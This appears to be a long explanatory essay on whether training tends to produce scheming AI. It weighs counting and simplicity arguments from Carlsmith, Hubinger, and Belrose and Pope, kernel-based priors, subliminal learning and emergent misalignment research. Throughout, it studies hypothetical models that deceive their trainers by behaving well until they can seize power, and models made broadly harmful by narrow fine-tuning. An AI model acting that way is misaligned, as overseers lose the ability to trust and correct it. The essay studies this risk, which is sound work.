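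Carlsmith also explains why even an enormous count might not matter. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 steps could cancel the ratio, and Carlsmith's understanding is that training a very large model may take more than a million. But this works only if the steps favor non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically throughout training, a Bayesian learner's odds between them never change. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if scheming lowers reward somewhat, for example because it requires extra reasoning. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible.

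In a footnote, he concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure instead of a count. A measure gives each set of possibilities a size, as area does for regions of a map, and a probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1. The dispute that followed depends on which measure to use.

### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

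In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that reasoning with the same structure as the strict argument leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, they write, whereas a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. This reasoning implies that more networks overfit than generalize and that, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

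Their example is the addition network, which could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the $N=99{,}999{,}008$ problems outside its training set. Suppose that every function fitting the training problems were equally likely. There are about $2^N$ ways to choose which half of the remaining problems a function gets right, and each right answer has a probability of 1/19,999. The probability of getting at least half of them right is then roughly

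$$\frac{2^{N}}{19{,}999^{N/2}}\approx10^{-185{,}000{,}000}.$$

The network generalized anyway. The overfitting argument also implies that larger networks generalize worse, because they can express more functions and most of the additional functions are bad. Belrose and Pope point out, however, that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, at least under the maximal update parametrization.

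Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to its path through parameter space.

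These results refute any argument that treats all functions fitting the training data as equally likely. Belrose and Pope believe the results refute the hazy argument too, since there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that before anyone had trained such networks, giving overfitting substantial weight would have been reasonable. In his extension of the story of Bob, Bob spends an afternoon playing golf in a city with a thousand movie theaters and only a hundred golf courses. This tells us that he likes golf, but little about where he eats. Inferring the absence of scheming from the absence of overfitting requires a property that SGD prefers, that explains why networks generalize, and that schemers lack. Behaving consistently during and after training is not clearly such a property,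 because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

This reply seems right to me as a point about evidence, since a failed argument for scheming is not an argument against it.

 The figure of 0.1% therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as Belrose and Pope's claim about low-frequency functions.

Another commenter objected that networks avoid overfitting today only because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The experiments on random networks give the first claim some support. Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks generalized significantly worse on simple targets when the initial weights were large, so good generalization depends partly on settings that practitioners have learned to use.

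### Indifference depends on how we divide the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which says to assign equal probability to every possible outcome if we have no reason to favor any of them. The principle works for coins and dice, which people designed to be fair, but it fails even for dice if we divide the outcomes more finely. A falling die can rotate about three axes, and if all its final orientations were equally likely, it would often come to rest on a corner. A coarser division also fails, since "either it happens or it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%.

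The same problem arises for scheming. If the possibilities are "schemer" and "non-schemer", indifference gives scheming a probability of 1/2. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could score well, including schemers, and indifference among these gives 1/4. Indifference among individual goals gives nearly 1.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes avoiding such contradictions by applying the principle only to variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behavior, we could then apply the principle to its goals but not to its behavior, which would save the argument for scheming while rejecting the one for overfitting. Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, and they add that it would not save the argument for scheming anyway, because they think behavior is more fundamental than goals. But a network's parameters explain both its behavior and any goals it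 has, so Huemer's restriction arguably implies that we should count parameter settings.

Carlsmith replied that rejecting the principle leaves some reasonable probabilities unexplained. If you wake up in one of a thousand identical white rooms, a probability of about 1/1,000 for being in room 734 seems reasonable, even though nobody set up a fair lottery to assign rooms. He asked what other account would explain this case and still exclude scheming. One difference is that the rooms are already divided into a thousand units, whereas goals are not already divided into units.

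### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose version of the counting argument Carlsmith cites, agreed that counting functions is unsound but said he had never meant to count them. A commenter on Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* likewise wrote that the people best known for counting arguments do not endorse the one that counts functions.

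Hubinger explained the mistake with a set of points on a straight line. The line is a single function, but an enormous number of programs compute it, because comments or other unused material can be added to the shortest one. The mistake is to count the line as only one way to fit the points, compare it with the many functions that memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, and conclude that a learner should memorize.

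Another commenter gave a numerical example in which a network amounts to a computer program of exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a lookup table of the training data takes up half a megabyte, the other 4 million bits are free, which gives $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ variants. If a one-kilobyte rule produces the same training outputs, 7,992,000 bits are free, which gives $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ variants, or $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many as the table has.

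In general, a program that needs $K$ of $M$ bits has $2^{M-K}$ variants, which is a share of

$$\frac{2^{M-K}}{2^{M}}=2^{-K}$$

of all programs. Each bit saved doubles the count. For this reason, a commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin.

Counting programs no longer predicts overfitting, but it doesn't clearly predict scheming either. The commenter with the megabyte example considered a program that runs a sensible algorithm in training and does something else otherwise. It needs a function that recognizes training, and the bits for this function reduce the number of variants. On the other side, a program that must pursue the intended goal has to specify it, whereas a schemer's goal could be whatever happens to be in memory. If specifying the intended goal takes $b$ bits and a schemer's additional machinery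 takes $c$ bits, the ratio of schemers to non-schemers is about

$$2^{\,b-c},$$

provided that nearly every goal would motivate scheming. With $b=100$ and $c=80$, schemers are about a million times more numerous. If we swap the two numbers, they are a million times rarer. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real AI system.

These counts may not carry over to networks, since wide networks make the parity of many bits improbable even though a very short program computes it. Turner argues that the relevant question for networks is how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder to answer than a question about the number of functions. The answer depends on how many parameter settings produce each function, and it must allow for the symmetries of the architecture. For example, reordering the 40 units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, which gives up to $40!$,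 or about $8\times10^{47}$, equivalent settings. This factor is about the same for schemers and non-schemers, so it cancels when the two are compared, but other factors might not.

A participant in the debate drew the natural conclusion that counting goals at least makes it clear why someone might think there are more schemers, but the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers is empirical and could easily be false. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for that claim, and Turner reports that Hubinger agreed we don't understand parameter space well enough to make such arguments effectively.

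### A prior taken from the network itself

Hubinger said he usually thinks of the argument as a count over infinite bit strings, in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program of $K$ bits then has probability $2^{-K}$, as in the megabyte example. He granted that this prior is a poor model of neural networks, and said one should replace it with the prior closest to deep learning that still allows theoretical reasoning.

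Someone defending Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the NNGP is exactly such a prior, and that using the NTK to simulate training, perhaps with corrections for finite width, could make it more realistic. Hubinger welcomed the suggestion as the sort of counting argument he likes, but warned that it is hard to connect low-level properties to high-level ones like deception. The other side then challenged him to produce an NNGP counting argument, saying they had never seen one.

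The proposal has a clear advantage over counting goals, because the architecture and the distribution of initial weights determine the measure. There is also evidence that SGD selects functions roughly as often as sampling from this prior would. An argument of this kind would have four steps:

1. Compute the prior $P(f)$ over functions that random weights produce.
2. Condition on the training data $D$ to obtain the posterior $P(f\mid D)$.
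3. Define the set $S$ of functions that count as scheming.
4. Add up the posterior probability of that set:

$$P(S\mid D)=\int_S dP(f\mid D).$$

### The recipe applied to two cues

The model with two cues is small enough that all four steps can be carried out. On the conflicting input $(2,-1)$, a positive output follows the first cue and a negative output follows the second.

Let the prior make the weights on the two cues, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, independent standard Gaussian numbers. Conditioning on the training data leaves only weights with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=1$, which form a line:

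$$\beta=(0.4,\,0.2)+\frac{z}{\sqrt5}\,(1,-2),$$

where $z$ is again a standard Gaussian number. The training data fix the position of this line but say nothing about $z$. On the conflicting input, the output is

$$f(2,-1)=0.6+\frac{4z}{\sqrt5},$$

which has mean 0.6 and variance $16/5=3.2$. The first cue decides the sign when the output is positive, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{3.2}}\right)\approx0.63,$$

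where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The second cue wins with a probability of about 37%.

Gradient descent on this model gives exactly the same result as sampling if it starts from weights drawn from the prior. Each update moves the weights along $(2,1)$, the direction of the training inputs, so the perpendicular component keeps its random starting value, $z$.

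The probability depends heavily on the spread of the starting weights. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$ instead of 1, the mean output is still 0.6 but the variance becomes $3.2\sigma^2$.

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ of the starting weights | Probability that the first cue wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 51% |

Someone who knew only that there are two cues might say 50%, which is close to the answer for large starting weights but far off for small ones. The choice of inputs also matters. With one cue of size 2 against ten cues of size 1, and $\sigma=1$, the same calculation gives the large cue a 45% chance, but the diagonal network with tiny starting weights always follows it.

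The recipe also works for the seven-bit example of a hidden switch, where kernel regression outputs 0.47 when the cue is off. If we treat the ReLU kernel as the covariance of a Gaussian prior, the output on any such input has a standard deviation of about 0.96, so it stays positive with a probability of about 69%. A bias toward smooth functions therefore protects only weakly against reversal when the cue changes, at least for this kernel and this tiny set of inputs.

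With other architectures, the training data may provide no information about the outputs on new inputs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) considers random networks whose depth and width grow together at a suitable rate. With appropriate settings, the outputs on different inputs approach independent standard Gaussians if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition and ReLU does not. The result relies on an approximation that drops terms of order $1/n^2$ in the width $n$. Under such a prior, the output on a new input is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the training labels were, so the NNGP would reproduce the indifference that Belrose and Pope object to.

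### Nobody can say which functions scheme

In the two small examples, defining the set $S$ was trivial because the behavior was the sign of one output. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* proposes using the rest of the recipe to compare ways of labeling new inputs, but concludes that we learn "not too much" about alignment from the theory, because abstract concepts like deception are hard to express in terms of eigenfunctions.

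For a language model, a definition would have to specify which prompts present a real opportunity to gain power and which responses exploit it. A function assigns a response to every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Whether a response exploits an opportunity may also depend on facts about the world that the prompt doesn't contain, such as whether a password still works.

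Scheming also involves many responses at once. Suppose that a function's outputs on 20 real opportunities were independent and equally likely to be cooperative or harmful. The probability that it misbehaves at least once would be 99.9999%, but the probability that it misbehaves every time would be only about one in a million. Most functions that go wrong on new inputs would do so haphazardly, like the agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its observations upside down. Counting all of them as schemers would greatly exaggerate the risk. The kernel determines how strongly outputs on different inputs are correlated, but we can use this only after specifying which inputs are the opportunities.

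By the usual definition, a schemer behaves well in training because doing so serves another goal. A function describes only what a network does, so even a perfect list of behaviors would leave out this motive. One can define the set of functions computed by networks that behave well until a real opportunity arises and then seize power competently. But this set might include a network that acts from a learned habit with no hidden plan, and it would exclude a schemer that never meets an opportunity it considers good enough.

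*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* suggests some easier targets. One could use the kernel to check whether a network treats a picture of a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass. This would indicate whether the network relies on the animal or the background, much like the question about the coin and the end of the level. The paper also raises the possibility of proving that a network is very unlikely to learn an algorithm from a certain class, such as limited forms of tree search. That would be harder, because an algorithm is an internal process and many algorithms can compute the same function.

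Computing the prior and conditioning on the data can cause problems too. In a comment under the post, one of its authors described a test of the method on a three-layer ReLU network trained on five points. The trained network had a small upward bump where the prior also favored a higher value. But the prior's density kept rising until the value reached about 3, and the network had no spike of that size. At another location, the network's bump went in the opposite direction from the most probable of the values tested. The author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or an error in the code.

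Supplying these probabilities for today's language models would be far more difficult. Developers train them first on text and then on responses and rewards, and some of the later data depend on what the model did earlier. In another comment, one of the post's authors notes that the kernel picture leaves out how the result depends on the path of training, so it is hard to use for fine-tuning. Networks in the feature-learning limits have no NNGP prior.

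Another, more optimistic argument in the comments is that a different prior could support predictions if it reproduced how real networks generalize, even if it didn't explain how they learn features. This is correct, and such a prior would solve the problem of finding a realistic one. But we would still have to define scheming as a set of functions before we could calculate its probability.

### Bertrand's paradox

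A forum post from May 2026 used Bertrand's paradox to reopen the question of whether counting is evidence at all when we don't know the sampling process. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

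- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circle. If we rotate the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint, the chord is longer when the second endpoint falls on the opposite third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The chord is longer when the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
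- Choose a random point in the disk and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer when the point lies within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

All three methods treat some quantity as uniformly distributed, and none is correct until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post argues that counting goals involves a similar arbitrary choice. Counting goals reduces a complicated mind to a point in a space of goals, which can distort relative sizes in the way a flat map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

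One commenter objected that the choice of space hardly matters, because minds that value human happiness would occupy a tiny share of almost any space. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and has the same weakness. The objection has some force, since different measures can agree. If every plausible way of drawing a chord gave a probability below 1%, we would not need to know which one was used. But "plausible" then has to mean something like "similar to how training works", and a space of goals chosen for convenience may not qualify.

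The commenter then made the example more concrete by considering every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network of fixed design. Some settings would yield a superintelligent AI, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The author called this a more reasonable starting point but compared it with counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced intelligent animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to create a training process that reliably produces friendliness in the same way.

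For neural networks, developers determine how the "chord" is drawn by choosing the distribution of initial weights, the data and the optimizer. In the kernel limit, these choices are enough to calculate probabilities, as in the example with two cues, where no paradox arises once we fix $\sigma$. The step from functions to goals remains arbitrary, and the post's comparison with map projections fits best there.

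The two sides ended closer together than their opening statements suggested. The post's author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how training works, whereas Belrose and Pope's title claims they provide none. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in determining how training changes the initial distribution. He illustrated this with the first numbers that came to mind: a chance of 1 in $10^{9999}$ that a random superintelligent network is friendly, about 20% if developers start from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. On those numbers, the final estimate depends almost entirely on how pretraining and fine-tuning change a model's goals rather than on the count.

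## Are some goals simpler for a pretrained model to adopt than others?

Some goals are probably simpler to adopt than others, but the differences look small once a model has learned the relevant concepts, and nobody has measured them for schemers' goals. Language models learn most of their concepts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then adjust the models' behavior by fine-tuning them on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Defining honesty from scratch would take a long program, but a pretrained model may need only a slight change in its parameters to pursue it. One way to calculate how large a change a behavior requires is to use the pretrained model's kernel.

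### A model in three parts

The simplicity argument that Carlsmith answers comes from Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk. He assumes that developers train on situations varied enough to expose mistakes like the CoinRun agent's, so a model must fully understand what they want in order to score well. He then divides the model into a world model, an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal in that world, and the goal itself. The length of the code needed to write the model down is roughly

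$$C(\text{model})\approx C(\text{world model})+C(\text{optimization})+C(\text{goal}).$$

Every high-scoring model has to understand the world and plan in it, so Hubinger assumes these models differ only in how much code it takes to specify their goals.

An "internally aligned" model has the designers' objective written into it, which takes a lot of code if the objective is complicated. A "corrigibly aligned" model has an instruction to find out what the designers want and do it. This is shorter, but the instruction must pick out the right thing in every training situation. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows whatever it sees first, a simple rule that fails if the first thing it sees is a person. A deceptively aligned model needs only some long-term goal, such as paperclips, and works out while running that it should do what the designers want for now. Its goal doesn't get longer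 as the designers' objective gets more complicated, so Hubinger concludes that deceptive alignment must eventually become the simplest option. He is less worried about pretraining, where the objective is just to predict text.

Because each bit of code saved doubles the number of programs, this argument is largely the counting argument in another form, so the two are not independent evidence. Carlsmith also warns that the large number of possible schemers may make "training produced a schemer" a simple hypothesis without making any particular schemer's algorithm simple.

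Hubinger accepts that a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it. He thinks this reasoning slows the model down but doesn't add to its code, because the model works out that it should please its designers in its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input, rather than storing that conclusion in its weights. A training process that favored fast computation would therefore work against schemers.

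He doubts that such a process could compete, and cites an experiment with language models of different sizes on a translation task. The smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test performance. But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representation, which changes how much a model computes in parallel but not how many steps it takes in sequence, so it is weak evidence about a penalty on long chains of reasoning.

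### The cost of pointing at a goal

Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to implement it. A network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other tasks that raise the reward. This is a reason to expect training to favor algorithms that are simple in this sense. It doesn't apply when simplicity is measured by the length of an imaginary Python program.

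He then estimates how much a schemer could save by not having honesty as its goal. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about

$$\frac{0.01\times10^{12}}{10^4}=10^6$$

parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, the saving would be about a millionth of the model's capacity.

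The true saving should be much smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate the behavior its designers want. The models differ only in the extra machinery needed to pursue a concept that both already have. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both does not obviously need more machinery to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

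One could still imagine that a model stores its concepts in a numbered database, where higher numbers take more bits to write. If the intended goal were at location 12,634 and a goal that motivates scheming were among the first 100, pointing to the second goal would take about 7 fewer bits. Even if the model knew $2^{50}$ concepts, or about $10^{15}$, a 50-bit address would be enough for any of them. At one parameter per bit, the difference is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith therefore thinks that any simplicity advantage for schemers' goals may be very small.

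Whether 50 bits is small depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each bit halved the probability, the simpler goal would be about $10^{15}$ times as likely. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring if training saves parameters only because they are useful elsewhere, but not if training samples programs according to their length. He declines to assume that training samples this way. Hubinger says he does not know whether designers would need to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits or 10,000, and a cap of 50 would put it near the low end of that range.

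The saving also has to outweigh anything extra that a schemer needs. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect could take extra parameters as well as extra time. A saving of fifty parameters is very small, so even a modest amount of extra machinery could make schemers more complex overall.

A strong preference for simple goals would also imply that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals connected to their training, such as collecting gold forever. One possible reply is that training makes the concepts it uses easier to adopt as goals, but the intended goal is among those concepts, so it would become easier to adopt too.

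This assumes the model stores its concepts in its weights. If the shortest program that performed well contained little more than the laws of physics and derived everything else while running, it would have no stored concept of honesty for a goal to refer to, and an aligned model would have to specify its objective in full. Language models do not seem to work this way, since they answer questions about honesty without simulating the physical world. For them, the relevant measure is how complex a goal is given the concepts the model has already learned.

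### A random network has nothing to reuse

The kernel of a randomly initialized network cannot provide this measure because it has no learned concepts, and pretraining adds none in the kernel limit. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a 2021 forum post, raises this as an objection to kernel accounts of deep learning. Practitioners often train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another with less data, which works well when the hidden units have learned to represent things both tasks need, such as curves or elements of grammar.

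In the kernel limit, the hidden units hardly change and the kernel stays fixed. Suppose that a network in this limit learns a function $f_A$ in pretraining and then trains on a second task with inputs $X$ and labels $y_B$. It ends at

$$f(x)=f_A(x)+k(x,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}\bigl(y_B-f_A(X)\bigr).$$

The second term is kernel regression on the remaining errors, using the same kernel as a randomly initialized network. Only the old output carries over from pretraining, and only where the new data don't correct it.

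Pretraining can increase the error on a new task. Take an eigenfunction whose learnability is 0.2 with the new examples, so kernel regression recovers a fifth of it on average. Suppose pretraining has taught the network this function exactly, and the new target is $-1$ times the function. After training on the new task, the network ends on average at $0.8-0.2=0.6$ times the function. Without pretraining it would have ended at $-0.2$ times the function. Pretraining has therefore quadrupled the squared error of the average prediction, from 0.64 to 2.56, even though both tasks depend on the same feature.

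When a network learns features from a task with target function $f_A$, its kernel aligns with the labels and gains the component $f_A(x)f_A(x')$. This component is the same for $-f_A$, so the task and its reverse both become easy to learn. Similarly, a person who understands honesty can use the concept to tell the truth or to lie.

### The kernel after pretraining

If $\theta_0$ now denotes the parameters at the end of pretraining, the tangent kernel at $\theta_0$ is known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. As long as the network stays close to its linear approximation around $\theta_0$, this kernel gives an exact price for a change of behavior. Let $r$ be the list of changes that we want in the outputs on some inputs. The smallest change in the parameters that produces them satisfies

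$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2=r^\top\mathbf K^{-1}r.$$

A behavior is simple to adopt in this sense if a small change to the model's parameters can produce it. The size of the change needed depends on the concepts the model has learned, because they affect its gradients.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether fine-tuning stays in this regime. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in blanked-out words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Most of their experiments turned the task into filling in a blank. For example, they could add "It was" and a blank to the end of a film review, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

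Malladi and colleagues said that fine-tuning showed kernel behavior only if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly the same. They report that kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those showed kernel behavior. The thresholds for kernel behavior, which they acknowledge choosing by hand, are lenient, since a linear model can miss up to half of the improvement and still pass.

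| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy of kernel regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Polarity of short phrases (MPQA) | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

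The figures are for SGD training with 64 examples per label. The last five tasks in the table consistently failed to show kernel behavior, and Malladi and colleagues think the prompts for those tasks were the cause. The prompt for question types was only a colon, which gives the model little indication of what to fill in, and some of the prompts for sentence pairs produced ungrammatical text.

Their theory explains why the prompt should matter. If a wide pretrained model already nearly solves the task, the errors that drive training are small, so the parameters hardly move and the linear approximation holds. Without a prompt, the researchers had to add a new output layer, and the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel grew to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been only 3. But the theory doesn't account for everything. The kernel could often solve QNLI even though the model did little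 better than chance on it before fine-tuning, and the kernel fell short on MNLI even though the model started well above chance.

This suggests that the kernel describes fine-tuning best when fine-tuning brings out something the model can already do, and less well when long reinforcement learning builds new abilities. The experiments also used a small model and few examples, and the kernel for Adam applies only to the early part of training.

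Later studies support a qualified version of the claim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear, though it calls linearized networks unrealistic in other respects. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel of a language model changes during fine-tuning while its directional structure remains remarkably stable. If the kernel changes only by an overall factor $c(t)$, then the errors follow

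$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-c(t)\,\mathbf K\,r,$$

and the network passes through the same functions as it would with a fixed kernel, only at a different speed. The paper infers that fine-tuning mostly amplifies directions that the model had at the start.

Developers can also force fine-tuning to stay nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained parameters. They prove that the distance moved after time $t$ is at most a constant times

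$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

This never exceeds $1/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. The bound on the gap between the network and its linear approximation still grows with time, so it guarantees less as training gets longer. A very strong penalty can also hurt performance. Fine-tuning without such a penalty is not always close to linear, as Malladi and colleagues showed.

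### Concepts in the kernel

We can use the kernel to measure how easily a model can adopt a goal only if the kernel contains the concepts that the goal uses. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) looked for known concepts in small networks by computing the kernel at the end of training. One network learned to add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 plus 15 gives 6. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve this problem using sine and cosine waves.

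The network first fitted its training examples and then, around the 90th pass through the data, suddenly began to answer new problems correctly. The kernel's eigenvalues fell off in two sharp steps. The eigenvectors above the first step were present even before training and corresponded to waves in each of the two numbers separately. Training added a second group to the kernel at about the time the network began to generalize. These eigenvectors corresponded to waves in the sum and the difference of the numbers, and so captured the quantity the task required.

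The paper version, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), extends the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model. On simple stories, the kernel's leading directions matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did. This is encouraging, but parts of speech are much easier to label than honesty or the pursuit of power, and a match does not show that the model can easily turn a feature into a goal.

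### Traits can pass through unrelated data

The linear approximation has a surprising consequence for how two models influence each other when they start from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) includes a first-order theorem about this, and a short calculation gives the basic result.

Suppose a "teacher" moves a small distance $\delta_T$ from the shared starting point $\theta_0$, perhaps because someone trains it to have a certain trait. A "student" at $\theta_0$ then takes one step of gradient descent to imitate the teacher's outputs on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. These inputs can be about anything. To first order, the outputs of the two models differ by $\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\delta_T$, so the student moves by

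$$\delta_S=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\delta_T\bigr)\nabla f(x_i).$$

Taking the dot product with the teacher's move gives

$$\delta_S\cdot\delta_T=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\delta_T\bigr)^2\ge0.$$

Every term is a square, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the teacher's move was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged to first order. A student that imitates the teacher on one subject can therefore pick up a trait that concerns another subject.

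The result requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. If they don't, their gradients differ, the terms are no longer squares, and the sum can be negative. Even with a shared starting point, the effect may be too small to notice, since the sum can be tiny or zero if the inputs' gradients are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's move. The formula is also the same for every trait, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an inclination to help people to pass from teacher to student more readily than an inclination to harm them.

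### Broad and narrow misalignment

The experiments that come closest to testing which objective a pretrained model adopts are on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data makes it harmful in other areas too. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they trained a model on insecure code, and they loosely attributed it to a "malicious persona". The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "do harm generally", much as the CoinRun data fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

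Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with other narrowly harmful datasets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They mention that experts surveyed before the original results came out had found such an outcome highly unexpected. Expert intuition about which rule would be simpler for a model to learn was evidently a poor guide. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a 2026 paper by Soligo and several coauthors argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

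A pretrained kernel could produce such a preference. Suppose an output measures how harmful the model's behavior is in each of ten contexts, such as coding, medicine and finance, and starts at 0 in all of them. Suppose also that the kernel is 1 between each context and itself and 0.9 between any two different contexts, because the gradients mostly share one general feature for harmful behavior. Training the output to 1 in coding alone then raises it to 0.9 in each of the other nine.

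The formula for the smallest change in the parameters gives the price of each alternative:

| Change in behavior | Squared change in parameters |
|---|---|
| Harmful in all ten contexts | 1.10 |
| Harmful in coding, unchanged in the other nine | 9.01 |

The narrow solution requires a parameter change with about eight times the squared norm, because the model has to build up a feature specific to coding and cancel the general one everywhere else. If its parameter change is limited to the norm the broad solution needs, the narrow solution reaches an output of only 0.35 in coding. Its squared error there is 0.42, while the broad solution's is 0. Comparing the two at an equal parameter norm therefore measures which one the kernel is biased toward.

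Which solution is simpler depends on how similar the contexts are under the kernel. If the kernel between different contexts were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the narrow solution would be simpler than the broad one by a factor of about five. Randomly perturbing the parameters would not distinguish the solutions in this model, because in a linearized network the same perturbation changes the outputs by the same amount whatever the starting parameters. If a broad solution turned out to be more stable than a narrow one that fits equally well, the explanation would have to involve the network's nonlinearity or the loss function.

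Other experiments are consistent with the model having a general feature that fine-tuning can easily strengthen. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues induced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, by adding rank-1 adapters to just 9 of its layers. A rank-1 adapter can change a layer's output along only one direction, so the fine-tuning had little room to build an elaborate new mechanism. Malladi and colleagues' proof that low-rank adapters preserve the kernel requires a large enough rank, so it does not cover this experiment.

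Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to try to reach a different solution. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied saddle points.) None of their strong runs stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data as well or better. They could also use the activations that particular questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to those questions would be. This suggests that pretraining partly determines how far harmful behavior spreads. But failing to find a narrow solution with a handful of schedules does not show how much harder it is to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also criticizes studies of the effect for using different data and training setups.

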